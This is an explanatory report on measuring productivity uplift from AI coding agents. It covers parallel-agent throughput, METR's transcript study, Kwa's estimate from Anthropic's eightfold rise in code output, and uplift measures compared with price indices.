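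A laboratory's output also depends on who gets the speedup. If every new training method has to pass through two people who decide what to test at scale, and AI doesn't help them, a 10x uplift for everyone else may mostly lengthen the queue of methods awaiting their decision. If those two people get the 10x uplift instead, the laboratory may gain far more than any average over its staff would suggest. METR considers this a deeper problem than the choice between means, and knows of no way to infer the speed of AI progress as a whole from individual answers.

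## Output per hour when several agents work at once

If a person does one task after another, the task times add up to the length of the working day. A person using a coding agent can start a second task while the agent works on the first, so the times overlap. Each task can then take longer than it would by hand, even though the person finishes more tasks per day.

### Three clocks for one task

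There are three different times to measure when an agent does part of a task:

- Elapsed time runs from the start of the task until it is done, including any waiting.
- Human attention is the time a person spends on the task, for example writing instructions, answering the agent's questions and checking the result.
- Agent running time is the time agents spend working on the task, added up over all of them.

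When someone does a task by hand without interruption, the elapsed time equals the time they spend paying attention to it, and agent running time is zero. When agents do some of the work, these three times can differ by hours.

In the trial that METR began in August 2025, some developers found it hard to report how long a task had taken, because they often worked on something unrelated while waiting for the agent. Counting the wait measures elapsed time rather than the time the developer spent on the task. METR considers the reported times unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once.

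Agent running time, which OpenAI counts in agent-workdays, measures an input to the work and may have little to do with output. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) compared 2,124 runs of three coding agents on five benchmarks. In some runs several sub-agents worked at once, and in others the steps ran in sequence. Parallel work used more tokens, the units of text that models process, but its effect on success varied across tools and tasks. Long agent runs still need human attention. At OpenAI, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a human 4 to 8 hours.

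### Slower tasks, higher output

Little's law, a result from queueing theory, connects throughput to elapsed time:

- throughput = tasks in progress / elapsed time per task

It applies to long-run averages, as long as unfinished tasks don't keep piling up. The order of the tasks and how much they vary in length don't matter.

Suppose a developer does one task at a time by hand, and a typical task takes 2 hours. Their throughput is 1/2 task per hour. With an agent, each task takes 4 hours. The agent runs for 3 hours, the developer spends 45 minutes on instructions and checking, and the task waits 15 minutes for the developer's attention. If the developer keeps four such tasks going at once, throughput is 4/4, or one task per hour.

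| | By hand | With four agents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time per task | 2 hours | 4 hours | 0.5x speedup |
| Human attention per task | 2 hours | 45 minutes | 2.67x speedup |
| Agent running time per task | None | 3 hours | None |
| Tasks in progress | 1 | 4 | 4x |
| Tasks finished per day | 4 | 8 | 2x throughput |

Each task takes twice as long from start to finish as it would by hand, a time saving of −100%, yet the developer finishes twice as many tasks a day because several agents work at once. If the developer had used only one agent and waited for it each time, they would have finished 2 tasks a day, half as many as by hand.

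The speedup in human attention is higher than the throughput ratio because the 8 tasks need only 6 hours of attention, which leaves 2 hours of the day unused. The developer could fill those hours with more tasks of the same kind and finish 10.67 a day, or 2.67 times as many as by hand. That would require between five and six agents. More agents than that would only make tasks wait longer. With eight agents, throughput would still be 1.33 tasks per hour, so by Little's law each task would take 8/1.33, or 6 hours.

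The example optimistically assumes that each task needs the same attention however many agents are running. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 people in Microsoft's research organisation who regularly ran several agent sessions at once. Most typically ran three, often starting another to fill the time while they waited. All 14 said that coordinating and monitoring the sessions took extra effort. One found that when sessions overlapped in the same code, reconciling the differences took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have.

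Better tools can reduce this effort. Long and colleagues gave 16 developers short coding tasks, with and without software that helped them plan parallel work and showed which agent needed attention. With the software, developers completed 0.445 tasks per minute instead of 0.272, an increase of 63%, and their average peak number of simultaneous agents rose from 2.31 to 3.25. They had AI agents in both conditions, so the 63% gain came from better supervision, not from AI itself. They also didn't have to review or merge code, work that often limits output in real projects.

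### When saved time becomes throughput

Saving time on a task raises throughput only if people use that time for more work of the same kind. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. Those who had used generative AI for work in the previous week reported that it cut their working time by an average of 3.8%. If they had all spent the saved time on more of the same work, output would have risen by about 4%. But the correlation between time saved and change in output was only 0.008. Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the gains mainly as leisure on the job. These are self-reports from all kinds of occupations, and AI researchers may well use their saved time differently.

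Throughput also rises only if more work is available. If a developer fixes bugs as users report them, and four reports arrive each day, the developer will fix four bugs a day no matter how fast they work. Faster fixes reduce the number of open bugs and reach users sooner, but they leave throughput unchanged.

Review can also limit output. Suppose agents help a team write 20 code changes a day, but its reviewers can check only 10. The backlog of unreviewed changes grows by 10 a day until the team writes less or reviews less carefully. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that agents write 140 to 200 lines of code per minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40.

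Some data suggest that reviewers are already struggling to keep up. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites figures on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that sells software analytics. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it is merged into the project. The median time pull requests spent in review rose by 441.5% between each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use, and pull requests merged without any review increased by 31.3%. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, Anthropic engineering director Fiona Fung said in June 2026 that writing code rarely slowed her Claude Code team anymore, and that verification, code review and security had become the bottlenecks.

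Computing power can limit throughput in the same way when a researcher prepares more experiments than the available chips can run.

### Field experiments with GitHub Copilot

Researchers can avoid choosing between clocks by counting finished work. Cui, Demirer and colleagues did this in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (2025), using experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. In 2022 and 2023, the companies gave randomly chosen developers access to GitHub Copilot, or gave it to some teams earlier than others. The main outcome was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week.

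Across 4,867 developers, using Copilot increased weekly pull requests by 26%. If developers' hours stayed the same, this is a throughput ratio of 1.26x, or 21% less time per pull request. The gain is much smaller than in Peng and colleagues' trial of the same tool, where programmers did 126% more work per hour on a single short exercise.

The estimate is imprecise, partly because developers at all three companies completed no pull requests in most weeks. Its standard error is 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%. The estimates by company were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was statistically significant.

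The 26% estimate also applies to developers who took up Copilot because their company offered it. About 30% to 40% of developers never tried it, so the average effect of offering it was smaller. Evidence on quality was mixed. After developers adopted Copilot, reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of their code, but a smaller share of attempts to compile code succeeded at Accenture.

Cui and colleagues tested a tool that is now several generations old. In a follow-up covering later coding agents, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers one year earlier. For people using both autocomplete and agents, the estimated throughput ratio depended heavily on the unit of output:

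| Unit of output | Throughput ratio |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3x |

The study was not randomized, so the developers who chose to adopt AI may have differed from the others in ways the matching missed. A throughput ratio still needs a stated unit, because a developer who uses agents to write many more lines of code may publish only slightly more software.

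### METR's transcript study

METR used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts to estimate speedups of about 1.5x to 13x for seven of its staff, so nobody had to work without AI. For each person and day, the analyst divided the estimated time without AI by the time with it. METR calls this ratio a "time savings factor", but it is a speedup, not a percentage of time saved.

The time with AI was an estimate of how long the person spent attending to the work. The analyst divided each day into 10-minute windows and counted those in which the person typed at least one message to Claude Code. Each window counted once, even if the person was using several sessions. The method leaves out periods when only the agents were working, but it is rough because one short message counts as ten minutes and half an hour of reading code without typing counts as zero.

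GPT-5 estimated how long an experienced software engineer with full context would need to produce the same successful results without AI. It was told to leave out failed or abandoned work, time spent setting up agents, and time spent fixing trivial bugs that the agent had introduced. For long transcripts, GPT-4o first summarized what the agent had done, keeping the code changes in full.

The analyst checked these judgments against 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated times for 26 of their own transcripts, and one estimated the other 8 from the resulting pull requests and issue descriptions. GPT-5's estimates were within a factor of 2 to 3 of the human ones on average, and the correlation between the logarithms of the two was 0.83. With errors of this size, the method can distinguish a speedup of 1x from one of 10x, but probably not 3x from 4x.

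The results for the seven people were as follows:

| Person | Average main agents running at once | Hours per active day using Claude Code | Time savings factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.32 | 11.3 | 11.6x |
| B | 1.52 | 4.1 | 6.3x |
| C | 1.40 | 3.9 | 5.1x |
| D | 1.17 | 2.0 | 3.9x |
| E | 1.19 | 3.0 | 3.3x |
| F | 1.26 | 3.2 | 3.2x |
| G | 1.05 | 1.3 | 2.1x |

The published range is wider than the range in the table because it allows for variation from day to day.

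People who ran more agents at once tended to have higher factors. Person A wrote detailed plans and instructions for checking the work, which sometimes let agents run alone for one to three hours or more while A started other sessions. A had 2.2 times as many agents running as G and a factor 5.5 times as high, a larger gap than if the factor rose in proportion to the number of agents. METR's analyst thinks running agents in parallel may increase the factor substantially, but notes that the data don't establish causation. In METR's earlier trial, developers did one task at a time, so the trial may have missed gains from parallel work.

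The analyst treats the factors as a soft upper bound partly because GPT-5 probably overestimated the time without AI, since its estimates were longer than the human ones in most of the 34 cases. It tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining, and it could not detect when someone retried a failed task in a new session. Its estimates also assumed a generic engineer, while METR's staff specialize in the tasks they do and would have been faster. Several staff members estimated their own speedup for a few days, and all of their estimates were below the calculated factors.

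The transcripts also cover only work that people chose to give to Claude Code. In the sample of 8 transcripts, work they would otherwise have skipped made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. The bound is not strict because people may gain even more from AI in tasks outside Claude Code, though the analyst thinks this is unlikely for these staff.

The factor can be far from a believable gain in output. Person A's factor was 11.6x, so the 11.3 hours A spent with Claude Code on an average active day correspond to roughly 130 hours of engineering, more than three ordinary working weeks. A's most extreme transcript had a factor of 196x. In it, A typed two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 software tools, which GPT-5 estimated would have taken an engineer 785 minutes.

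### Saving 80 hours in a 40-hour week

A throughput ratio can also be turned back into hours, but the result is easy to misread. GitKraken's *Productivity Uplift*, a help page for a dashboard that tracks software teams, gives this formula:

- hours saved per developer per week = (volume ratio − 1) × 40

The volume ratio is the number of code changes per developer per week, divided by that number in an earlier baseline period. If a team makes 3 times as many changes as before, the formula gives 80 hours saved in a 40-hour week.

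The 80 hours are the extra weekly labor per developer that the team would have needed at its old pace to produce its present output. Three times the old output would have taken each developer 120 hours a week, and they work 40. The 80 hours can't be time saved, because nobody can save more hours than they work. The formula for time saved on the old amount of work would be 40 × (1 − 1/r), where r is the volume ratio. At 3x, the old week's work takes 13.3 hours, which saves 26.7 hours.

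| Volume ratio | GitKraken's "hours saved" | Hours saved on the old week's work |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 4 | 3.6 |
| 1.5x | 20 | 13.3 |
| 2x | 40 | 20 |
| 3x | 80 | 26.7 |
| 4x | 120 | 30 |

The first figure is always r times the second, so the two are close for small gains but diverge as gains grow. The GitKraken dashboard itself labels the figure "Additional Hours/Dev/Week", which is more accurate. Both columns assume that the changes are as large and as difficult as before. If developers split the same work into smaller changes, the volume ratio rises even though they produce nothing more.

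GitKraken also converts the hours to dollars by multiplying them by a developer's hourly rate. At $100 an hour, the 80 hours are worth $8,000 a week, twice what the developer costs at that rate. This values the extra changes at what they would have cost at the old pace, whether or not the company would have paid that much for them. GitKraken warns that the dollar figure is accurate only to an order of magnitude and that the formula doesn't separate the effect of AI from other changes, such as hiring more senior developers.

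## From faster coding to a more productive researcher

A researcher who codes four times as fast does less than four times as much research, because the rest of the job takes as long as before. Their gain depends on how much of the week they used to spend coding, and on how useful extra code is without more of the other work.

### Amdahl's law for a working week

Suppose a researcher spends a fraction b of the week on coding before AI, and 1 − b on everything else. AI then makes coding g times as fast. If they do the same work as before, coding takes b/g of a week and the rest still takes 1 − b. The speedup for the whole week's work is therefore:

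- 1/((1 − b) + b/g)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much faster a program runs when only one part of it is sped up. The overall speedup is the harmonic mean of the two parts' speedups, g and 1, weighted by the share of time each part took before AI. As g grows, b/g approaches zero, so the overall speedup cannot exceed 1/(1 − b).

For the example researcher, b is 0.5 and g is 4. In a 40-hour week, the coding that used to take 20 hours now takes 5, and the other work still takes 20. The same work therefore takes 25 hours, a speedup of 40/25, or 1.6x. Even instant coding would leave the 20 hours of other work, which limits the speedup to 2x.

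| Time share of coding before AI | Coding 2x as fast | Coding 4x as fast | Coding 10x as fast | Instant coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.14x | 1.23x | 1.29x | 1.33x |
| 50% | 1.33x | 1.6x | 1.82x | 2x |
| 75% | 1.6x | 2.29x | 3.08x | 4x |

Once coding is several times as fast, a researcher's productivity depends more on the share of time they used to spend coding than on any further speedup. A researcher who used to code for a quarter of the week becomes 1.23 times as productive overall when coding is 4 times as fast, and instant coding would add little to that.

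Amdahl's law applies to a fixed mix of work. If the example researcher fills the 15 free hours with more work in the same mix, they spend 8 hours a week coding and 32 on other work, and produce 1.6 times as much of each.

### When the researcher can change the mix

Once code takes less time to write, researchers may want more of it relative to their other work. Whether that helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one activity makes up for less of another.

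Two activities are complements if more of one is worth little without more of the other. Kwa compares them to left and right shoes. In research, code for forty new experiments is of little use if nobody has time to read the results. Substitutes can replace each other, like butter and margarine. A researcher might write code that tests every plausible setting of a training method instead of thinking about which setting is best.

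An elasticity of exactly 1 lies between the two cases and gives the Cobb-Douglas form, a standard formula in economics:

- research output = (amount of code)^b × (amount of other work)^(1 − b)

With this formula, output is highest when the researcher spends a fraction b of their time on coding, however fast coding becomes. The amount of code then grows by a factor of g while other work stays the same, so the uplift is g^b. For the example researcher, this is 4^0.5, or 2.0x. They still code for 20 hours a week, because cutting coding to 8 hours would give an uplift of only 1.6x.

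The general form allows any constant elasticity of substitution, and economists abbreviate it as CES. If c is the amount of code and o the amount of other work, each relative to its level before AI, then:

- research output = (b × c^ρ + (1 − b) × o^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

A researcher who divides their time to get the most output multiplies the ratio of coding hours to other hours by g^(σ − 1). Below an elasticity of 1, faster coding therefore means fewer coding hours, and above 1 it means more. Substituting the best hours into the formula gives the uplift, U:

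- U = (b × g^(σ − 1) + 1 − b)^(1/(σ − 1))

At an elasticity of 0, this is Amdahl's law. As the elasticity approaches 1, it approaches g^b. The example researcher's results are:

| Elasticity | Hours of coding per week | Amount of code | Uplift | Uplift with instant coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed mix) | 8 | 1.6x | 1.6x | 2x |
| 0.5 (complements) | 13.3 | 2.67x | 1.78x | 4x |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 20 | 4x | 2.0x | No limit |
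| 2 (substitutes) | 32 | 6.4x | 2.5x | No limit |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 40 | 8x | 4x | No limit |

The same coding speedup could produce an uplift anywhere from 1.6x to 4x, depending on the elasticity. We can work out the elasticity from how the researcher divided their time before and after AI, provided they chose those hours to maximize output. For example, if coding fell from 20 hours to 13.3, the elasticity is 0.5.

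It also matters whether a time share comes from before or after AI. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, calculated the gain in output when AI makes an activity 5 times as fast and that activity takes up 10% of a person's time:

| Elasticity | Gain if the 10% is from before AI | Gain if the 10% is from after AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7% | 40.0% |
| 0.5 | 12.0% | 26.2% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
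| 2 | 40.0% | 8.7% |
| Infinite | 400% | Not possible |

The two columns run in opposite directions because people change how much time they spend on an activity when AI speeds it up. With an elasticity of 0, an activity that takes 10% of the time now must have taken 36% before AI, so speeding it up saved a lot of time. With an elasticity of 2, it took only about 2% before, so the person hardly did it until AI made it faster. For small speedups, the elasticity makes little difference. If AI makes half of someone's work 1.1 times as fast, the gain is between 4.8% and 5.0% for every elasticity from 0 to 2.

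Cunningham guesses that AI mostly speeds up substitutes, such as literature reviews and fact checks that people would otherwise skip. He also warns against assuming a constant elasticity when speedups are large. If gold became 99% cheaper, people would start making many ordinary things out of it, but you couldn't learn this from a small drop in today's price. Similarly, how researchers respond to a 2x coding speedup may be a poor guide to how they would respond to a 20x speedup.

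### Economists' models of research bottlenecks

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones models research as a large set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. The strength of bottlenecks in the model depends on a parameter equivalent to the elasticity of substitution between tasks. An earlier study that Jones co-wrote, covering hundreds of scientific and technological fields, suggests an elasticity of about 0.5 for the median field. That study measured how results varied with the people doing the research, so it is only indirect evidence about the effects of better machines.

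An elasticity of 0.5 tightly limits how much machines can speed up research by improving at a narrow range of tasks. Jones assumes that machines account for a third of research spending. If they became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, research would progress (2/3)^−2 = 2.25 times as fast. If AI handled only half of those tasks and the rest still needed equipment such as microscopes, research would progress at most 1.44 times as fast.

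Automating more tasks has a much larger effect. If machines were infinitely productive, automating a quarter of the tasks that people do now would allow up to a 4x increase in progress, and automating 90% would allow up to 225x. Jones's limits are for a fixed research budget and describe the initial effect, before discoveries become harder or easier to make.

As evidence that bottlenecks are strong, Jones points out that computers already do some research tasks far better than people. A calculation for a large statistical analysis might take a lifetime by hand and a minute by computer, yet progress in economics has not sped up nearly as much. Jones expects bottlenecks to be weaker in fields such as pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking.

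Jones associates Amdahl's law with an elasticity of 0.5, while Cunningham associates it with 0. Both are correct, because Jones holds the hours spent on each task fixed, while Cunningham lets the researcher adjust them. With an elasticity of 0.5, the example researcher gets an uplift of 1.6x if they keep coding for 20 hours, as Amdahl's law predicts, and 1.78x if they move 6.7 of those hours to other work. Once the researcher has chosen the best hours, Amdahl's law holds only if the elasticity is 0.

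A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Outsiders can't fully check this conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

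### Anthropic's eightfold increase in code

Companies rarely publish how fast their researchers code, but they can easily count lines of code. At Anthropic, the number of lines merged per engineer per day was roughly constant from 2021 to 2024. According to Kwa, it had reached 2.5 times that level by the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times by the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, it was 8 times the 2024 level.

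Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that 8x is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". It also says it doesn't reward staff for writing more lines. Staff opinions on quality vary, but many thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly as good by mid-2026.

Anthropic attributes the 8x increase to "the typical engineer", but Kwa notes that it is an average (total code divided by the number of contributors), so the median contributor's increase could be different. Counting pull requests, a larger unit, gives a smaller increase. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* reports a 67% rise in pull requests merged per engineer per day as more of its staff adopted Claude Code, though not necessarily over the same period as the 8x increase.

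### What eight times as much code implies

In July 2026, Kwa used the 8x figure to estimate the serial labor multiplier for Anthropic's researchers (the equivalent speedup of all their work). Kwa started by assuming that coding took half of their time before AI, that AI speeds up only coding, and that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be.

The 8x is an increase in total code, which Kwa calls M. It differs from the coding speedup, g, because researchers may now spend more or less time on coding:

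- M = g × (coding time with AI / coding time before AI)

If they had halved their coding time, for instance, they would need to code 16 times as fast to produce 8 times as much. Using the CES rule for how people divide their hours, Kwa derives:

- M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

Together with the formula for U, this fixes both the coding speedup and the uplift for any given elasticity. With M = 8, the results are:

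| Elasticity | Implied coding speedup | Time share of coding with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| 0.3 | About 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 0.7 | 12.5x | 32% | 2.80x |
| 1 | 8.0x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 1.5 | 5.7x | 70% | 2.86x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The uplift is close to 2.8x in almost every row because two effects nearly cancel. If code and other work are complements, extra code adds little value, but researchers would also spend less time coding. Producing 8 times as much code in less time requires a very large coding speedup, which frees many hours for other work. If code and other work are substitutes, extra code is more valuable, but part of the increase comes from spending more hours coding, so the speedup must be smaller.

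This is partly a coincidence. Kwa shows that, for elasticities near 1, the effects cancel exactly when M is e², or about 7.4, which is close to 8. The same formulas give a much wider range for larger increases in code. If M were 30, the uplift would be 3.5x at an elasticity of 0.5 and 8.5x at an elasticity of 2. The method will therefore become less reliable if code output keeps growing quickly.

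Even so, Kwa argues that code output is a better starting point than coding speed, because it also reflects how people choose to spend their time. If we knew only that researchers coded 8 times as fast, the uplift could range from 2.2x to 4.5x for elasticities between 0.5 and 2.

The 8x figure also provides evidence about the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0, researchers would want code and other work in fixed proportions, so they could use at most 1/(1 − b) = 2 times as much code. An elasticity of 0.3 would mean that they code 114 times as fast and spend only 3.5% of their time coding. Kwa finds this implausible and concludes that the elasticity is at least 0.5. Jones's figure for the median research field is right at this limit. Data on how Anthropic's researchers divide their time would narrow the range further.

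### Low-stakes and high-stakes code

AI probably helps more with low-stakes code, such as a quick script for a chart, than with code for an expensive training run. A count of lines gives both kinds equal weight, so it will overstate the gain in productivity if most of the new code is low-stakes.

In a second version of the model, Kwa assumes that the speedup for high-stakes code is the cube root of that for low-stakes code, so 27x for one would mean 3x for the other. The two kinds are complements with an elasticity of 0.5, and researchers still spend half of their time on coding. The results depend on how much of their coding time went to low-stakes code before AI:

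| Low-stakes share of coding time before AI | Low-stakes speedup | High-stakes speedup | Kwa's uplift | Uplift with corrected weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.4x | 2.1x | 2.33x | 2.76x |
| 70% | 13.8x | 2.4x | 2.39x | 2.62x |
| 50% | 22.6x | 2.8x | 2.49x | 2.49x |
| 30% | 44.9x | 3.6x | 2.66x | 2.40x |

The last column corrects an inconsistency in Kwa's calculation. In every row except the one for 50%, Kwa's weights for the two kinds of code imply that researchers divided their time before AI differently than the model assumes. Correcting the weights reverses the trend down the column but barely changes the middle of the range.

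Kwa considers shares outside 30% to 90% implausible. A lower share would require speedups above 45x for low-stakes code, while a higher share would leave very little time for work such as code review and large experiments. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift from coding agents alone is about 2.5x.

This is compatible with Anthropic's April 2026 figure of less than 2x for overall progress, though that figure may be out of date. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up Anthropic's overall progress by about 1.7x, based on METR's later assessment. They consider this much more significant than a labor multiplier of the same size.

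### What could bring the estimate below 2x

If half of research time is spent on coding, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives an uplift below 2x when useful code has grown less than fourfold. For the uplift to be that low, the published 8x would have to overstate the true increase by more than a factor of 2. Kwa considers three reasons for such an overstatement plausible.

AI may write more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and their code was between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long with AI (95% confidence interval). Dividing the 8x by Kwa's rough central estimate of 1.83x would reduce it to 4.4x. The model with two kinds of code then gives an uplift of 1.84x to 2.08x.

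Kwa doubts that verbosity explains more than a factor of 2, because code output rose from 2.5x to 8x after AI was already writing most of the code, and the newer models don't seem much more verbose. But Kwa concedes that code could become more bloated if researchers no longer have time to read it.

Researchers may also produce code that is barely useful because writing it now takes so little time. At METR, one such project was a web interface for monitoring long agent runs. The CES model partly accounts for this, since extra code loses value quickly when the elasticity is low. Kwa also argues that the code can't be worthless if people use their time sensibly. Most people get a speedup of less than 25x on it, so it should be worth at least 4% as much as important code that would take equally long to write by hand.

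But people may spend too many hours on code because it is fun or convenient, or because their company encourages it. All of Kwa's formulas assume that researchers divide their hours to get the most research done, which Kwa calls "somewhat dubious". The error from this assumption probably grows with uplift. Kwa still thinks these three effects are unlikely to bring the uplift below 2x, especially if AI also helps with work other than coding.

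A fourth possibility is that AI makes a small part of coding more than 20 times as fast and helps with almost nothing else. Kwa finds this implausible, because researchers now write very little code of any kind by hand.

The uplift also depends on the assumed time share of 50%. Under Cobb-Douglas, 8 times as much code gives an uplift of 8^b, where b is the share of time spent coding before AI. This is 3.5x if coding took 60% of the time, 2.3x if it took 40%, and exactly 2x if it took a third. A share below a third would bring the uplift below 2x even if every line of code were as useful as before.

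Other assumptions may make the estimate too low. If AI also made the rest of the work 1.3 times as fast, the Cobb-Douglas figure would rise from 2.83x to 3.22x. Code output was still growing, and Kwa estimates it was above 10x by the end of the second quarter.

Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. Nate Rush agrees that an uplift of 2x is plausible for a single researcher but thinks Kwa draws too much from one metric. Rush estimates that if AI's code is 1.5 times as verbose and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5x, which would mean an uplift of only about 1.6x under Cobb-Douglas. Rush is also less sure than Kwa that it makes little difference which employees the 8x figure covers.

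## Which work to count: old tasks, new tasks or value

The example researcher has two uplift figures so far. With AI, they could do their old week's work 1.6 times as fast, and they produce 2.0 times as much research if their output follows the Cobb-Douglas formula. They still code for 20 hours a week, but would need 80 hours to write that code by hand. Including their 20 hours of other work, the work they do now would take 100 hours a week without AI instead of 40, which gives a third uplift figure of 2.5x.

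METR's note on task substitution has three measures of uplift: on old tasks (1.6x), in value (2.0x) and on new tasks (2.5x). Under a few assumptions, they always come in this order, from smallest to largest.

### The three formulas

T₀ and T₁ are again a task's times without and with AI. Let n₀ be how many times a person did that task in a typical week before AI, and n₁ how many times they do it now. V is the value of a week's work. Then:

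- uplift on old tasks = Σ(T₀ × n₀) / Σ(T₁ × n₀)
- uplift on new tasks = Σ(T₀ × n₁) / Σ(T₁ × n₁)
- uplift in value = V(n₁) / V(n₀)

The first two formulas differ only in which list of tasks they use. "New tasks" means everything the person does now that AI is available, including work that AI doesn't help with.

The third formula needs a unit for value, such as revenue or the number of papers. When people can only say which of two weeks was better, not by how much, Cunningham and Whitfill measure value in time. They divide the least time someone would need to reach a given level of value without AI by the least time they would need with AI.

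### An engineer with two kinds of work

METR illustrates the measures with a software engineer who works an 8-hour day. Without AI, a document and a pull request each take an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't change the time for a document. The engineer spends half the day on each, with or without AI, so their daily output goes from 4 documents and 4 pull requests to 4 documents and 8 pull requests.

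- Old tasks: 4 documents and 4 pull requests take 4 + 4 = 8 hours without AI and 4 + 2 = 6 hours with it. The uplift is 8/6 = 1.33x, or +33%.
- New tasks: 4 documents and 8 pull requests take 4 + 8 = 12 hours without AI and 4 + 4 = 8 hours with it. The uplift is 12/8 = 1.5x, or +50%.
- Value: METR supposes that a day's value is √(documents × pull requests). This was √(4 × 4) = 4 and is now √(4 × 8) = 5.66. The uplift is 5.66/4 = 1.41x, or +41%.

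The square root is the Cobb-Douglas formula with equal weights, so an even split of the day is best both before and after AI.

The uplift in value is above 33% because the engineer changed the mix of documents and pull requests. If they had kept writing equal numbers, they could have produced 5.33 of each in 8 hours, worth 33% more than before. The uplift is below 50% because, without AI, the engineer could match the new day's value without writing all 8 pull requests. Writing 5.66 of each would be worth as much and take 11.3 hours instead of 12, and 11.3/8 is 1.41, a 41% uplift.

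The measures differ more when AI has a larger effect. In METR's second example, a pull request takes 5 hours by hand and 1 hour with AI, and a document takes an hour either way. With AI, half a day on each produces 4 documents and 4 pull requests, compared with 4 documents and 0.8 of a pull request without it.

- Old tasks: 8 hours without AI and 4 + 0.8 = 4.8 hours with it, so 8/4.8 = 1.67x, or +67%.
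- New tasks: 4 + 4 × 5 = 24 hours without AI and 8 hours with it, so 24/8 = 3x, or +200%.
- Value: √(4 × 0.8) = 1.79 before and √(4 × 4) = 4 now, so 4/1.79 = 2.24x, or +124%.

The gap between the measures has no upper limit if people now do a lot of work that they hardly did before AI.

What a trial measures depends on when participants choose their tasks. Cunningham notes that most developers in METR's early-2025 trial had not been using AI when they listed their tasks, so the tasks they listed were close to old tasks. Participants in later trials are used to AI and will list different work. Results from the early and later trials are therefore hard to compare, even if the method is otherwise the same.

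### Why the measures come in this order

If the uplift on old tasks is L, a person with AI can finish their old week's work in 1/L of a week, so in a full week they could do L times as much of each old task. If value grows in proportion to the work done, that week would be worth L times the old one. They are free to choose a better mix of tasks, so the week they actually choose is worth at least L times the old one.

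The other step uses the uplift on new tasks, N. Without AI, this week's work would take N weeks. In a week before AI, the person could therefore have done 1/N of everything they do now, worth 1/N as much. They chose different work, which must have been worth at least as much as that. This week's work is therefore worth at most N times the old week's.

In the researcher's case, N is 2.5. Before AI, they could have done a scaled-down version of their present week by coding for 32 hours and doing other work for 8. Under Cobb-Douglas, this would have produced 80% as much as their actual pre-AI week, which had 20 hours of each.

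The proof depends on three assumptions:

- People choose their tasks to get the most value from their time.
- They know how much AI speeds up each task.
- Value scales in proportion, so doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much, and half as much is worth half.

It also assumes that people work the same hours as before and still value the same things. If these assumptions hold, a study that measures only old tasks gives a lower bound on the uplift in value, and a study of new tasks gives an upper bound. The median answers in METR's survey of technical workers fit this pattern, with a higher uplift for time on present tasks than for value.

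All three measures are equal if AI speeds up every task by the same factor, or if people must do their tasks in fixed proportions.

### The same problem in measuring the cost of living

Economists proved this ordering for prices in the 1920s. To measure inflation, a statistical agency can compare what the same basket of goods costs at two dates. As the National Research Council's *At What Price?* (2002) explains, a Laspeyres index uses the basket people bought at the earlier date, and a Paasche index uses the later date's basket.

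Neither exactly measures the change in the cost of living, because people switch to goods that have become relatively cheap. If the price of beef doubles, some households buy chicken, so their cost of living rises less than the cost of the old basket. To account for this, the Russian economist Konüs defined a true cost-of-living index in 1924. It is the least money needed to reach a given standard of living at the new prices, divided by the least needed to reach it at the old prices.

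Replacing money with working time turns this into a theory of uplift. The price of a task is the time it takes, and the basket is the list of tasks. Price indices fall when things get cheaper, while uplift rises, so each uplift is one divided by an index:

| Price index | Measure of uplift | Index in the first engineer example | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres (old basket) | Old tasks | 6/8 = 0.75 | 1.33x |
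| Konüs (same standard of living) | Value | 0.71 | 1.41x |
| Paasche (new basket) | New tasks | 8/12 = 0.67 | 1.5x |

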